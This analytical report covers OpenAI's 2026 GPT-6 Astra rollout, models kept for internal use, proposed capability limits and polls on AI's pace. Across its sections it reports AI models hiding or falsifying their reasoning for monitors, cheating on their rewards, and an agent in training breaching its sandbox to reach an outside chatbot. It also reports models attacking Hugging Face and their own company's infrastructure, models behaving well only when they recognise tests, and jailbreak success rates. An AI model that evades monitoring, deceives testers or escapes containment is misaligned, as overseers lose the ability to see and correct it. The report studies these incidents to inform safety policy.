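The comparison somewhat overstates Astra's advantage over earlier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the company designed its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so low scores for those models are expected. Half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, which makes them a fairer test of whether Astra's resistance carries over to new attacks.

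A determined attacker can also try more than once. If ten different jailbreaks each had an independent 8.5% chance of working, at least one would work 59% of the time (1 − 0.915^10). For Sol the figure would be above 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that resists one jailbreak often resists similar ones. These tests also leave out the classifiers that check requests in the released product. Still, the calculation shows why OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone for a model rated Critical.

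OpenAI also tested whether Astra would misbehave without a malicious user. It turned the hardest ExploitGym tasks into traps in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the assigned problem. Sol, running without its normal safeguards, attempted such an attack in 56% of the tests according to OpenAI's announcement of 1 September, though Fast Company Middle East reported 48.2% at the launch. Astra never attempted one. When OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 of its employees' programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehaviour.

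Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not show the model is reliable in other settings. The caution is right, especially for a test modelled on an incident the company was trying hard not to repeat.

It is difficult to say how much of this improvement came from the delay, because OpenAI compares Astra with Sol, not with the early August version of Astra. It also credits the better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed the data used at the start of training. The delay more clearly gave OpenAI time for security engineering: encrypted copies of the model, tighter isolation, the alignment test that now precedes staff use, and a period of restricted internal use. Lessons from that internal use shaped the monitoring of reasoning and actions that OpenAI then applied to customers.

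Astra's reasoning, however, is harder to monitor than that of OpenAI's earlier models. Safety advocates strongly criticised the company for this, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6 Astra上线首日翻车* (2026). They found it especially worrying because such monitoring had revealed key details of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI accepted that the decline in monitorability was serious. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring, according to Axios.

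The critics have a good point, because OpenAI had spent part of the delay extending to its customers a safeguard that was becoming less dependable. OpenAI answers that it relies first on the model's good behaviour and second on monitoring, and its tests suggest that the behaviour has improved. A few more weeks of the same work probably wouldn't have solved the problem, which OpenAI says still needs research.

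### Launch day for some

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at about 11 a.m. California time on Thursday 3 September. Franzen (2026) reported in *'Welcome to the AGI era'* that customers outside Daybreak had to wait, including those who use OpenAI's models through Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. In its forum post, *Introducing GPT-6-Astra*, OpenAI promised a rollout "in phases to everyone".

Pro subscribers were the angriest. They pay $100 or $200 a month and were used to getting new models on the first day. Their complaints filled the replies to OpenAI employees' launch posts on X, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout* (2026). Altman apologised for a "messy" rollout and wrote that he hoped people could use Astra over the weekend but couldn't promise it. He also admitted to a problem publishing the launch announcement.

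The mood on the forum was milder. One hobbyist who restores old games was jealous of the people with early access who were filling social media with their projects, and wished for a lottery. Another user suggested that early access required 100,000 followers. A third, who described himself as a casual user, said he would accept slower service if it kept prices low.

### When Plus subscribers got Astra

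Reports differ on whether Plus subscribers got access on 4 or 5 September, mostly because of time zones. 凤凰网's *奥尔特曼致歉“GPT-6 Astra AI上线混乱* (2026) gives 5 September, but it was published at 8.47 a.m. Chinese time, which was 5.47 p.m. on 4 September in California. By then Altman had announced that all Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise users could use the model. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* also gives 4 September, citing Thibault Sottiaux, who leads Codex at OpenAI.

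The correct date for Plus is therefore 4 September in the United States, when OpenAI opened access less than 31 hours after the launch, though some accounts received it later. OpenAI had warned that Plus and Business users might have to wait a few days, according to it-daily's *ChatGPT Astra Reaches Plus Subscribers for 20 US Dollars a Month*, so Pro and Enterprise users probably got access first, but only by hours.

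Many Plus subscribers then opened ChatGPT and could not find Astra. The app now has separate modes for conversation (Chat), longer jobs (Work) and programming (Codex), and what a customer got depended on both the plan and the mode:

| Plan | Astra in Work and Codex | Astra in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|
| Free and Go | No | No |
| Plus, $20 a month | From 4 September, within a limited allowance | No |
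| Pro, $100 a month | From 4 September | Up to 50 messages a week |
| Pro, $200 a month | From 4 September | Up to 200 messages a week |
| Business | From 4 September | Yes, introduced gradually |
| Enterprise | From 4 September, if the customer's administrator switched it on | Yes, with the administrator's permission |

OpenAI's launch announcement had promised Astra to "all ChatGPT Plus" users without mentioning these limits. In the forum thread *Clarification Needed*, a long-standing Plus subscriber argued that Work was no substitute for ordinary chat, where people had built up years of conversations, saved memories and projects. Others disagreed about whether Astra was still coming to Chat, and one had asked OpenAI's support staff without getting an answer.

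OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) show that paying customers began to get GPT-6 in ordinary chat on 7 October. The version for Plus subscribers uses GPT-6 Sol, while Astra remained available only through the "Pro" reasoning option. The subscriber's complaint was justified. The one-day wait called for an apology, but the difference between the plans lasted much longer, and OpenAI could have explained it in one line of the announcement.

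### A reset for each day without the model

Sottiaux announced compensation on the evening of the launch. Paid users would get one "banked" usage reset for each day they went without Astra, counting from 3 September. A reset immediately refills a customer's allowance for Work and Codex, which otherwise refills on a schedule. Customers can save a banked reset for when they want it.

The offer of free resets suited OpenAI and its heaviest users. A reset lets subscribers who regularly exhaust their allowance do a good deal more work, but it doesn't help those who never reach the limit. Subscribers on the Plus plan who use only ordinary chat gained least, because they didn't get Astra in chat and had little use for a reset. OpenAI treats free resets as discretionary promotional benefits, and they do not add usage credits.

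A cash refund would have been small. One day of a Plus subscription costs about 67 cents and one day of the more expensive Pro plan about $6.67, and subscribers could still use GPT-5.6 Sol while they waited. For a heavy user, a reset was probably worth more than a refund. But subscribers had mostly complained about their place in the queue, which neither a reset nor a refund could change.

### Safety, capacity or planning?

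Safety work fairly clearly caused the weeks of delay before the launch. The cause of the last day of delay is harder to establish, because OpenAI and the press gave several explanations.

Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reported that businesses would get access first so that they could address vulnerabilities. This can't explain much of the wait, because a day is far too short to repair important software and the version that subscribers were waiting for refuses advanced hacking tasks. OpenAI had also said on 1 September that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, and it has not reported any test or repair between the launch and the opening to subscribers.

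A shortage of computing capacity is a better explanation for the wait. An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that the limited start would let the company add computing power, because Astra is "a very large model". OpenAI's usage limits are consistent with this. It had tightened Plus subscribers' limits on Sol in late August, and it capped Astra in ordinary chat at 50 messages a week even for people paying $100 a month. Customers could buy credits for more usage, but they could not pay for earlier access.

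Safety measures contributed to the shortage of chips. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6 Astra上线，AGI时代真到来了吗？* (2026) estimated that monitoring Astra required about 20% more computing power, the same figure OpenAI had estimated for training and testing. If every 100 chips running the model need another 20 for monitoring, monitoring uses a sixth of the total. ChatGPT also had a large outage a few hours before the launch, at almost the same time as its rivals Claude and Grok, but 虎嗅网 found no evidence that Astra was involved.

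Capacity alone doesn't explain why Altman could not promise access by the weekend and then announced it the next afternoon. A company with a firm schedule for bringing chips into service could have given a better estimate. Altman's word "messy" and the trouble with the announcement suggest that planning was poor as well. OpenAI has published no account of those hours, so the exact cause remains unknown. Most likely, OpenAI was short of capacity, and poor planning turned the shortage into a public quarrel.

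### Friction once people had access

OpenAI had warned that Astra's checks could interrupt legitimate work, and it expected more friction at first than it ultimately wanted. In OpenAI's tests, the model itself was less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings, so most of the new interruptions would come from the systems placed around it.

These systems are more likely to interrupt long tasks by mistake. If the monitor wrongly stopped one harmless action in a thousand, a task of 20 actions would have a 2% chance of being interrupted, and a task of 200 actions would have an 18% chance. OpenAI has not published the real rate. It sells Astra for long tasks, and at the end of September it began offering "dots", agents built on the model that run all the time.

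The Hugging Face incident had shown that over-cautious safeguards can hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off OpenAI's agents, the models refused to help, and the company turned to an open-source Chinese model instead. The same could happen with Astra, since a request to find and repair a flaw can look like preparation for an attack. Vetting helps only defenders who have completed it beforehand, because a company under attack has no time to apply.

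### From GPT-5.4-Cyber to Daybreak Blue

OpenAI already had a way of giving security specialists more freedom than other customers. Earlier in 2026 it had made separately named versions of its models for their work, GPT-5.4-Cyber and then GPT-5.5-Cyber. With Astra it set different permissions for different groups using one model:

| Level of access | Who has it | What Astra will do |
|---|---|---|
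| Restricted | Accounts that OpenAI considers risky | Refuses a broader range of security requests than usual |
| Standard | Ordinary subscribers and API customers | Refuses advanced tasks such as discovering exploits |
| Daybreak | Approved organisations | Helps with common defensive tasks, but won't develop exploits |
| Daybreak Blue | Defenders admitted after the first tests | Helps with advanced defensive work |
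| Alpha test | A small group, including the US government | Gives full access to its cybersecurity abilities |

Even the customers who received Astra on 3 September did not get the abilities that had led to its Critical rating. OpenAI reserved those for the alpha testers, whom it described to Forlini as people and organisations that protect critical infrastructure but declined to name. The company planned to watch how the model performed in this group before widening access through Daybreak Blue, but did not say what results it would need to see first.

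Owen objects that a developer can no longer buy the full model at any price, because access depends on who the customer is and on the account's standing. That is true, and the restriction is sensible for this danger, since a criminal can pay $200 a month as easily as anyone else. It still shuts out competent people OpenAI doesn't know.

On 29 September OpenAI began sharing some of the benefit more widely through Codex Security Cloud, a service that scans a customer's code for flaws, checks new changes as programmers make them and prepares repairs for a person to review. Customers can use the Daybreak Blue models only within the service. Like the scanning Anthropic began offering businesses in August, it gives companies repairs without giving them a general tool for breaking into computer systems.

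### The wait nobody could measure

The 27 days from the August notice until the launch were more than 20 times as long as Plus subscribers' wait after the launch. If Astra would have been equally useful to them every day, they lost far more in the earlier period. Counting all 27 days overstates that loss, though, because OpenAI could hardly have launched Astra on the day it announced that the model might be dangerous.

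Enthusiasts noticed the earlier wait. On 18 August 华尔街见闻 carried a headline suggesting that GPT-6 might appear that Thursday, though OpenAI had promised no date. As with Advanced Voice Mode, most subscribers felt the wait only once they could see the product. From 3 September they could also read that their plan was supposed to include it.

Most people lost little by waiting a day for Astra. Willison (2026), who also had no access on launch day, noted that the testing firm Artificial Analysis gave Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol the same score on its general index. Astra had a larger advantage at operating a computer, so the wait might have mattered to a subscriber with a deadline that Friday. According to figures OpenAI gave Franzen, Astra succeeded at 72.6% of one set of computer-use tasks and took about 40 minutes on each, while Sol succeeded at 65.7% and took 75 minutes.

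OpenAI could have avoided most of the anger by starting quietly with the Daybreak customers and holding its launch event a day later. The public didn't urgently need to hear about Astra on Thursday, since OpenAI had already warned about the model's hacking abilities on Tuesday. Anthropic, Meta and Google were announcing new models that week, which may explain the hurry, though nobody at OpenAI has said so.

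## Models kept inside the laboratories, autumn 2026

By November 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had models much stronger than Astra that the public may never use, according to people familiar with both companies. A developer can keep a model for its own staff indefinitely instead of releasing it. Such internal deployment prevents outsiders from misusing the model, but the model can still misbehave, and the developer can still use it to build a more powerful one.

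### What employees fear

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen anonymous sources. They said both companies had models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had proved difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Staff were also debating whether to reserve all future frontier models for internal use.

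The sources described two technical problems. First, a more capable model finds more ways to earn its reward in reinforcement learning by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or write a misleading version for the monitors.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It added that it had delayed the first phase of training for a recent model to improve security. In these statements, neither company disputed the sources' description of the models.

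Two dozen sources are a lot, but readers can't tell how many had used the models or how many were describing the same model. People who talk to journalists may also be more worried than their colleagues.

A few researchers have spoken under their own names. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Marks, a researcher quoted by Fortune (2026), said the most senior employees were the most concerned, and companies carried on because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

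Coxon left after four months, before any Anthropic stock had vested, so resigning cost him money. But Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026) also reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that a race would force companies to cut corners later. These statements are good evidence that staff are worried, but little evidence of what any particular unreleased model can do.

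### What is on the record

Anthropic disclosed an unreleased model, "Model 2", in its August risk report. According to the report, the model was noticeably better at many internal tasks, and staff used it heavily for programming, agent work and generating data. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that the improvement was not on the scale of the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos.

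Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, and said it routinely trains exploratory models that it never means to sell. So a company may keep a model internal without having judged it too dangerous for the public. A larger model might also need too much computing power to offer widely, even if it were safe. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan in September because Astra was using so much computing power.

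There is public evidence that some unreleased models are very capable. An Anthropic mathematician used a research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

There is also public evidence that a model can harm other companies without being released. The July attack on Hugging Face was mainly carried out by a research model that OpenAI had never planned to release, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). The model was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and no customer had access to it.

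### The pause of 20 September

On 20 September an OpenAI agent in training found a fault in its isolated environment and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began to investigate three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job after about two and a half hours. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added blocks at two independent layers of the system.

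KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* described the September pause as OpenAI's second in three months. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) had reported the first, which began in August. KQED linked the September pause to agents probing government websites, whereas 日本時事新聞 attributed it to the chatbot incident. OpenAI may have paused for both reasons.

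A gap that lets out a harmless-sounding question to a chatbot could also let out confidential data. OpenAI has since built a central control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher hasn't written an off switch into a program. The models' output also stops if the control system fails.

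OpenAI's monitoring now halts a job automatically when it detects that a model in training has reached the internet. This change is more useful than a 35-second stop, which would not have helped much in September unless somebody had given the order sooner, because most of the delay came after a person had started investigating.

### Reviews between stages and safety cases

OpenAI requires safety reviews between stages, and each review covers different protections. Isolation and monitoring matter most during research, but once employees use a model for ordinary work, OpenAI has to rely more on alignment and classifiers. After release, the company also investigates suspicious customers, sometimes across several accounts.

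If the evidence for safety falls short, OpenAI may stop training or decide not to release the model. If OpenAI never releases a model, the last review is the one before staff begin using it. OpenAI acknowledges that staff use greatly changes the risk.

OpenAI wants developers to base such decisions on safety cases, which are written arguments that a particular activity is safe enough, with evidence for every step. A safety case for the claim that a model can't reach the internet during training might list each possible route out, explain what blocks it, report the results of attempts to break through, and describe how staff would notice if a block failed. A reviewer can reject the argument if nobody tested one of the routes, even if nothing has gone wrong.

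In ordinary testing, a company often looks for signs of danger and proceeds if it finds none. With a safety case, the company must first show that the activity is safe. This partly addresses Brundage's complaint that OpenAI favoured release unless somebody could prove immediate danger.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says developers should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration and says they will be difficult to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. Nobody can yet calculate when a model will ignore an instruction the way engineers can calculate the load that will break a wing.

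### The risks that remain inside

A model in internal deployment has far fewer users than a public one, but it can have much more access to the company's most important systems, including its source code. A customer's agent that deletes the wrong file harms that customer, but an agent inside OpenAI that weakens a monitoring program could leave the company unable to see what its other models are doing.

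The developer may also use the model to build its successor, as Anthropic's use of Model 2 for programming and data suggests. Suppose a withheld model lets a company do 50% more research each month. After six months, the company has done work that would previously have taken nine, while outsiders who have seen only its public models may think it has done six months' worth. Withholding the model could also speed up research further, because the company can use the computing power that would have served customers.

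Customers and independent researchers start looking for faults in a public model on the day it comes out, but they can't test a model that is kept inside a laboratory. The outside assessors at OpenAI, who have agreed procedures for talking to employees and settling disputes, are a real improvement. But the arrangement is a pilot at one company, and the assessors need that company's permission to work there.

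A company can also make money from a model without letting anyone else use it. Mills describes the option of keeping the strongest models inside the company and selling products based on them for business, science and mathematics. Customers would get some of the benefit, but the company would decide which problems the models worked on. That would concentrate power even more than a limited preview does.

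### Why withholding may still be right

Releasing a model doesn't remove any of these internal risks. If the company is going to use the model anyway, release adds millions of users, some of whom will try to misuse it. Withholding is therefore safer in the short term. But it is harder to justify to employees who want to stop training, because not training the model would avoid the internal risks as well.

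The risk of theft weakens the case for withholding a model, but it isn't a strong reason to release one. Anyone who steals a model's weights gets it without the classifiers and account checks that protect the public version. A publicly hosted model can be stolen too, because its weights also sit on servers, possibly in more places. Public access also lets rivals train their own models on its answers. The risk of theft is mainly a reason to improve security, or to not build the model yet.

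Developers still need to improve their security. OpenAI acknowledges that in July its models compromised part of the company's own research infrastructure while running with reduced safeguards so that staff could test them fully. A company that couldn't contain its own models should not be confident that it can keep out a hostile state. OpenAI wants governments to require frontier developers to secure the systems they control.

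The limits of testing are a better argument for withholding a model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), published on 3 December, discusses where the company's tests fall short, including with models that know they are being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of difficult situations but recognises 95% of tests and behaves well in those. It will misbehave in only 0.5% of tests, so the developer will underestimate the problem by a factor of 20.

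But the developer uses much the same tests to decide whether employees may use the model. If the tests can't show that the model is safe for the public, the company needs to explain why they are good enough to justify giving it access to the source code. It could reply that it monitors all staff use and that employees are not trying to cause harm. This is a good answer to concerns about misuse, but a poor one to the risk that models will deceive their monitors, which Mills's sources say they have seen happen.

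### Agreed limits on capability

Rules about release don't restrain a company that never releases its best model, so OpenAI's leaders have proposed limits on how capable a model may become. Altman had already raised the idea of a voluntary joint pause with rivals at a staff meeting in September, according to Siddiqui. Agreement looked difficult because a month earlier, while OpenAI was slowing down, Anthropic had said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

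On 30 November, Altman and Brockman argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that developers should accept changing limits on how far superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability, may exceed people. They said developers should also have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new threshold. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if they could not understand it. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improve.

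In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the essay, Downes (2026) called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits". That is too harsh, because a company that had to stop until it could demonstrate its safeguards would face a limit. But the two principles don't specify who would judge the demonstration, and a company that judged its own demonstration could always let itself continue.

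The essay refers to perplexity as a measure of progress. In pretraining, the first phase of training, a model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. If it gives the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p. Perplexity is e raised to the average loss, and lower perplexity means better prediction. A model that always gives the correct token a 50% chance has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2.

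OpenAI's chief scientist had made the detailed proposal eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). The paper gives OpenAI's own figures, although they would help competitors see where the company stood. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.7. Under the proposal, developers would agree not to pass a limit based on perplexity and other measurements until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a replacement for reading a model's written reasoning.

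### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. He agrees that developers must avoid recursive self-improvement (AI building ever better AI) without human oversight, but he sees three problems with using pretraining loss as the limit.

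The measure misses what a model learns later from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) and Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, give these comparisons of OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | General capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Used here as the baseline | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
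| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, even though o3 was more capable. Kaplan's second objection is that a company could change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model, and so stay within the limit while giving up almost nothing. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning environments contributed to some recent incidents.

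A limit on loss might still slow progress. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity improve about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. At that rate, a year's progress would take about 23 months, with a plausible range of 16 to 34. Ivanov warns that the result may not apply to closed models. Companies under a limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, so the slowdown would probably be smaller.

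Developers would also have to measure loss in the same way. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic splits words into more tokens than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. If the total loss on a word is 1.4, the loss per token is 0.7 for a model that splits the word into two tokens and 0.47 for one that splits it into three. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, provided everyone used the same text.

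Kaplan wants developers to track three more things: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. On 6 December Lorica similarly argued that AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring deserve at least as much attention as performance. Kaplan's measures track the danger more directly but are harder to verify. A model that recognises a test may hide its ability to evade monitoring, and the companies hold most records of how much AI speeds up research.

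Pretraining loss is easier to check. An assessor already working at a company could run its unreleased model on text the company had never seen and report the result.

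## What users and the public say about the pace

Limits on capability of the kind OpenAI proposed would slow AI for everyone, from the subscriber who wanted Astra a day sooner to people who have never opened a chatbot. Companies and journalists often call all of these people "users", but they lose different things when a release comes late or too early:

| Group | What a delay costs them | What a hasty release costs them |
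|---|---|---|
| Paying subscribers | A better model that they may think they have already paid for | Faults in their daily work, or the loss of a model they relied on |
| Developers | Sales, if a competitor builds on a better model first | Products that misbehave in front of their own customers |
| Security professionals | Time to fix flaws before attackers find them | Attackers with the same tool on the same day |
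| Free users | A better model at no cost | Sudden changes, with no older model to go back to |
| People affected without using the model | Benefits that reach them through others, such as safer hospital software | Fraud, fake images, or an attack on a service they depend on |

The last group, people who are not customers, is large and has the least influence over a developer. A patient whose hospital loses its records to an attacker, for example, has no OpenAI subscription to cancel. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey in which 51% of American adults said they did not use chatbots.

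### Too fast, too slow or about right

Gottfried and colleagues at the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,119 adults from 17 to 23 February 2026. They asked, "Do you think artificial intelligence (AI) is advancing...", and 63% chose "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". The other 16% were not sure. The margin of error was 1.6 percentage points.

From 24 to 28 September, the AP-NORC Center asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI in the United States. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it was too fast and 8% too slow, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) gives the share who thought it was about right as 27%.

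Between the two surveys, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face and the government took two Anthropic models off the market, yet the "too fast" share hardly changed. The comparison is loose because almost everyone in the September poll gave a definite answer. If Pew's unsure respondents had done the same, its "too quickly" figure would probably have been higher. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a lower share, half of voters, from another September poll.

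In September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. In the February survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 68% of women and 58% of men held this view, with almost no difference between age groups, which ranged from 61% to 65%.

General worry about AI predates the releases held back in 2026. Pew Research Center (2026) found in a separate June survey that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, while 9% were more excited than concerned. The concerned share rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared, and has barely changed since.

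### How the question changes the answer

Because people can say AI is moving too fast without giving anything up, some pollsters include a tradeoff in the question. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* describes a Gallup survey in which respondents chose between keeping safety rules "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly" and developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, covered in The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI*, respondents chose whether companies should get AI right even if progress is slower, or move fast and risk mistakes.

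The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, asked 1,007 likely voters about several such choices on 10 and 11 June 2026. Its *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the full wording of the questions and a margin of error of 4.2 points.

| Choice offered | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safety rules and develop more slowly, or go as fast as possible with fewer rules (Vigers and Lall) | 80% | 9% |
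| Get AI right, or move fast and risk mistakes (The Daily Beast) | 77% | 23% |
| Support or oppose a formal safety review before release, after reading that it could slow innovation (AIPI) | 65% | 19% |
| Require developers to submit models for review, or leave it voluntary (AIPI) | 65% | 22% |
| Ban more powerful AI for now, or have no regulation of AI systems (AIPI) | 63% | 17% |
| Ban more powerful AI for now, or require safety measures (AIPI) | 21% | 66% |

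The two rows on a ban come from the same people on the same day, yet a campaigner could quote the first to show that Americans want to stop AI, and an AI company the second to show that they don't. Most respondents apparently wanted firm rules and picked whichever option came closest.

The same problem affects the Future of Life Institute's survey of 2,000 adults, conducted from 29 September to 5 October 2025. The institute campaigns for slower development. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) reports strong support for oversight like that of medicines, and nearly three-quarters of respondents supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. That phrase combines slowness with heavy regulation, so the result doesn't show how many people want AI to be slow for its own sake.

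Few people seem to object to slower progress in the abstract, but more change their answers when it could mean falling behind China. In a 2024 poll by America's New Majority Project, a conservative group, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19% to 33% after respondents had considered China becoming the world leader. Half still preferred limits. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reported a Politico poll in which 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were divided over slowing down if that meant falling behind.

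A Change Research survey of 2,702 registered voters, conducted from 3 to 7 April 2026, found clearer support for caution. Swartz's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that a majority preferred stricter rules even at the risk of losing the lead to China. The China argument therefore weakens support for caution but does not reliably reverse it.

According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 72% of Americans in a 2023 poll wanted to slow AI down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In a more detailed version of the question, 72% still wanted to slow it down, but 15% wanted to speed it up. This suggests that the extra support for speed came from people who had taken neither side.

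None of these questions includes the number of days respondents would have to wait for a model. Someone who supports a formal safety review may be imagining one that takes a week or a year, and may not expect to miss anything in the meantime. To learn whether subscribers accept staged release, a pollster would have to ask them something like "Would you wait 30 days for the next model so that outside experts could test it?"

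### What people do

Use of AI grew while opinion stayed negative. The share of American adults who use ChatGPT rose from 34% in early 2025 to 44% in February 2026, although Pew had changed its question slightly. That period includes the GPT-5 backlash, which didn't visibly drive large numbers of users away. But Pew would still count someone who cancelled a paid plan and kept using the free version.

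NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) shows daily personal use of AI rising from 14% to 21% of adults between April and November 2025. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows a later fall in the share who used AI almost every day, from 22% in February and March 2026 to 16% in June and July. Sampling error alone would rarely produce a fall that large in a survey of about 1,300 people, though the summer holidays may explain part of it.

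Cancellations are much harder to count. For the launches described in earlier sections, the evidence is written claims by customers that they had cancelled, and favourable figures that Altman chose to give. Customers who announce a cancellation may not actually cancel, and a company can report record use without mentioning how many subscribers left.

Switching is also often partial. In Pew's February survey, the shares of adults using each of seven named chatbots add up to 116%, though only 49% said they used any chatbot, so the average user has about two. A subscriber annoyed with OpenAI can do more work in Gemini or Claude for a month without appearing in any cancellation figures.

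There is even less evidence on open-weight models. Hugging Face turned to one when closed models refused to help it during an attack, and some people responded to GPT-4o's retirement by trying to build a substitute. These cases show that refusals and retirements can lead people to models outside the developer's control, but not how often this happens. Download counts wouldn't measure this, because one person can download a model several times and never use it.

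### Why launch-day complaints mislead

Replies under a launch post can overrepresent angry users, because they come from people who follow the company closely and feel strongly enough to write. Suppose a million subscribers are waiting for a model and 2% of them are furious. If one in ten of the furious subscribers posts a reply, and one in a thousand of the others does, furious subscribers write 2,000 of the 2,980 replies, or about two-thirds.

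Surveys miss people too, and Pew's cumulative response rate was 3%, counting everyone who declined to join its panel or later left it. But Pew approached people at random and weighted their answers to match the population by age, education, party and other traits. Nobody can do either with replies on X, where readers don't know which writers are customers.

Complaints can still help identify what went wrong. A single post, such as the Plus subscriber's complaint that Astra was missing from ordinary chat, can be enough to show that an announcement was unclear.

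### Wanting slower AI and the newest model

Some people who use AI also think it is advancing too quickly. Among Americans under 50, 63% use chatbots and at least 61% think AI is advancing too quickly. Even if all the non-users (37% of the group) think so, the remaining 24 points must come from users, which means at least 38% of chatbot users under 50 share that view. The true share is probably a good deal higher.

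Most heavy users of AI also think the government has done too little to regulate it. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of those who used AI many times a month or almost daily said so, compared with 71% of non-users, a gap within the margin of error. The two groups differed far more over AI's effect on the country, which 54% of non-users and 29% of heavy users expected to be negative.

People can consistently want slower AI releases and still want each new model as soon as it comes out. Suppose a new model is worth $300 a year to each of a million workers, but once they all have it, faster competition costs each of them $500 a year. A worker who refuses the model gives up $300 and reduces their own share of the harm by only a twentieth of a cent. Each worker therefore has good reason to take the model, but when they all do, each ends up $200 a year worse off. These workers might well vote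 for a rule that slowed releases for everyone, even if they would subscribe on the first day.

People also take "AI" to mean more than the next version of ChatGPT. When Pew asked what kind of AI came to mind first, 29% of respondents named chatbots and 8% named robots or science fiction. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported that more than half of the voters in an October poll opposed companies building superintelligence. A person can share that view and still want a finished model that helps with a spreadsheet. The two wishes eventually conflict, because the person's subscription helps pay for the next model.

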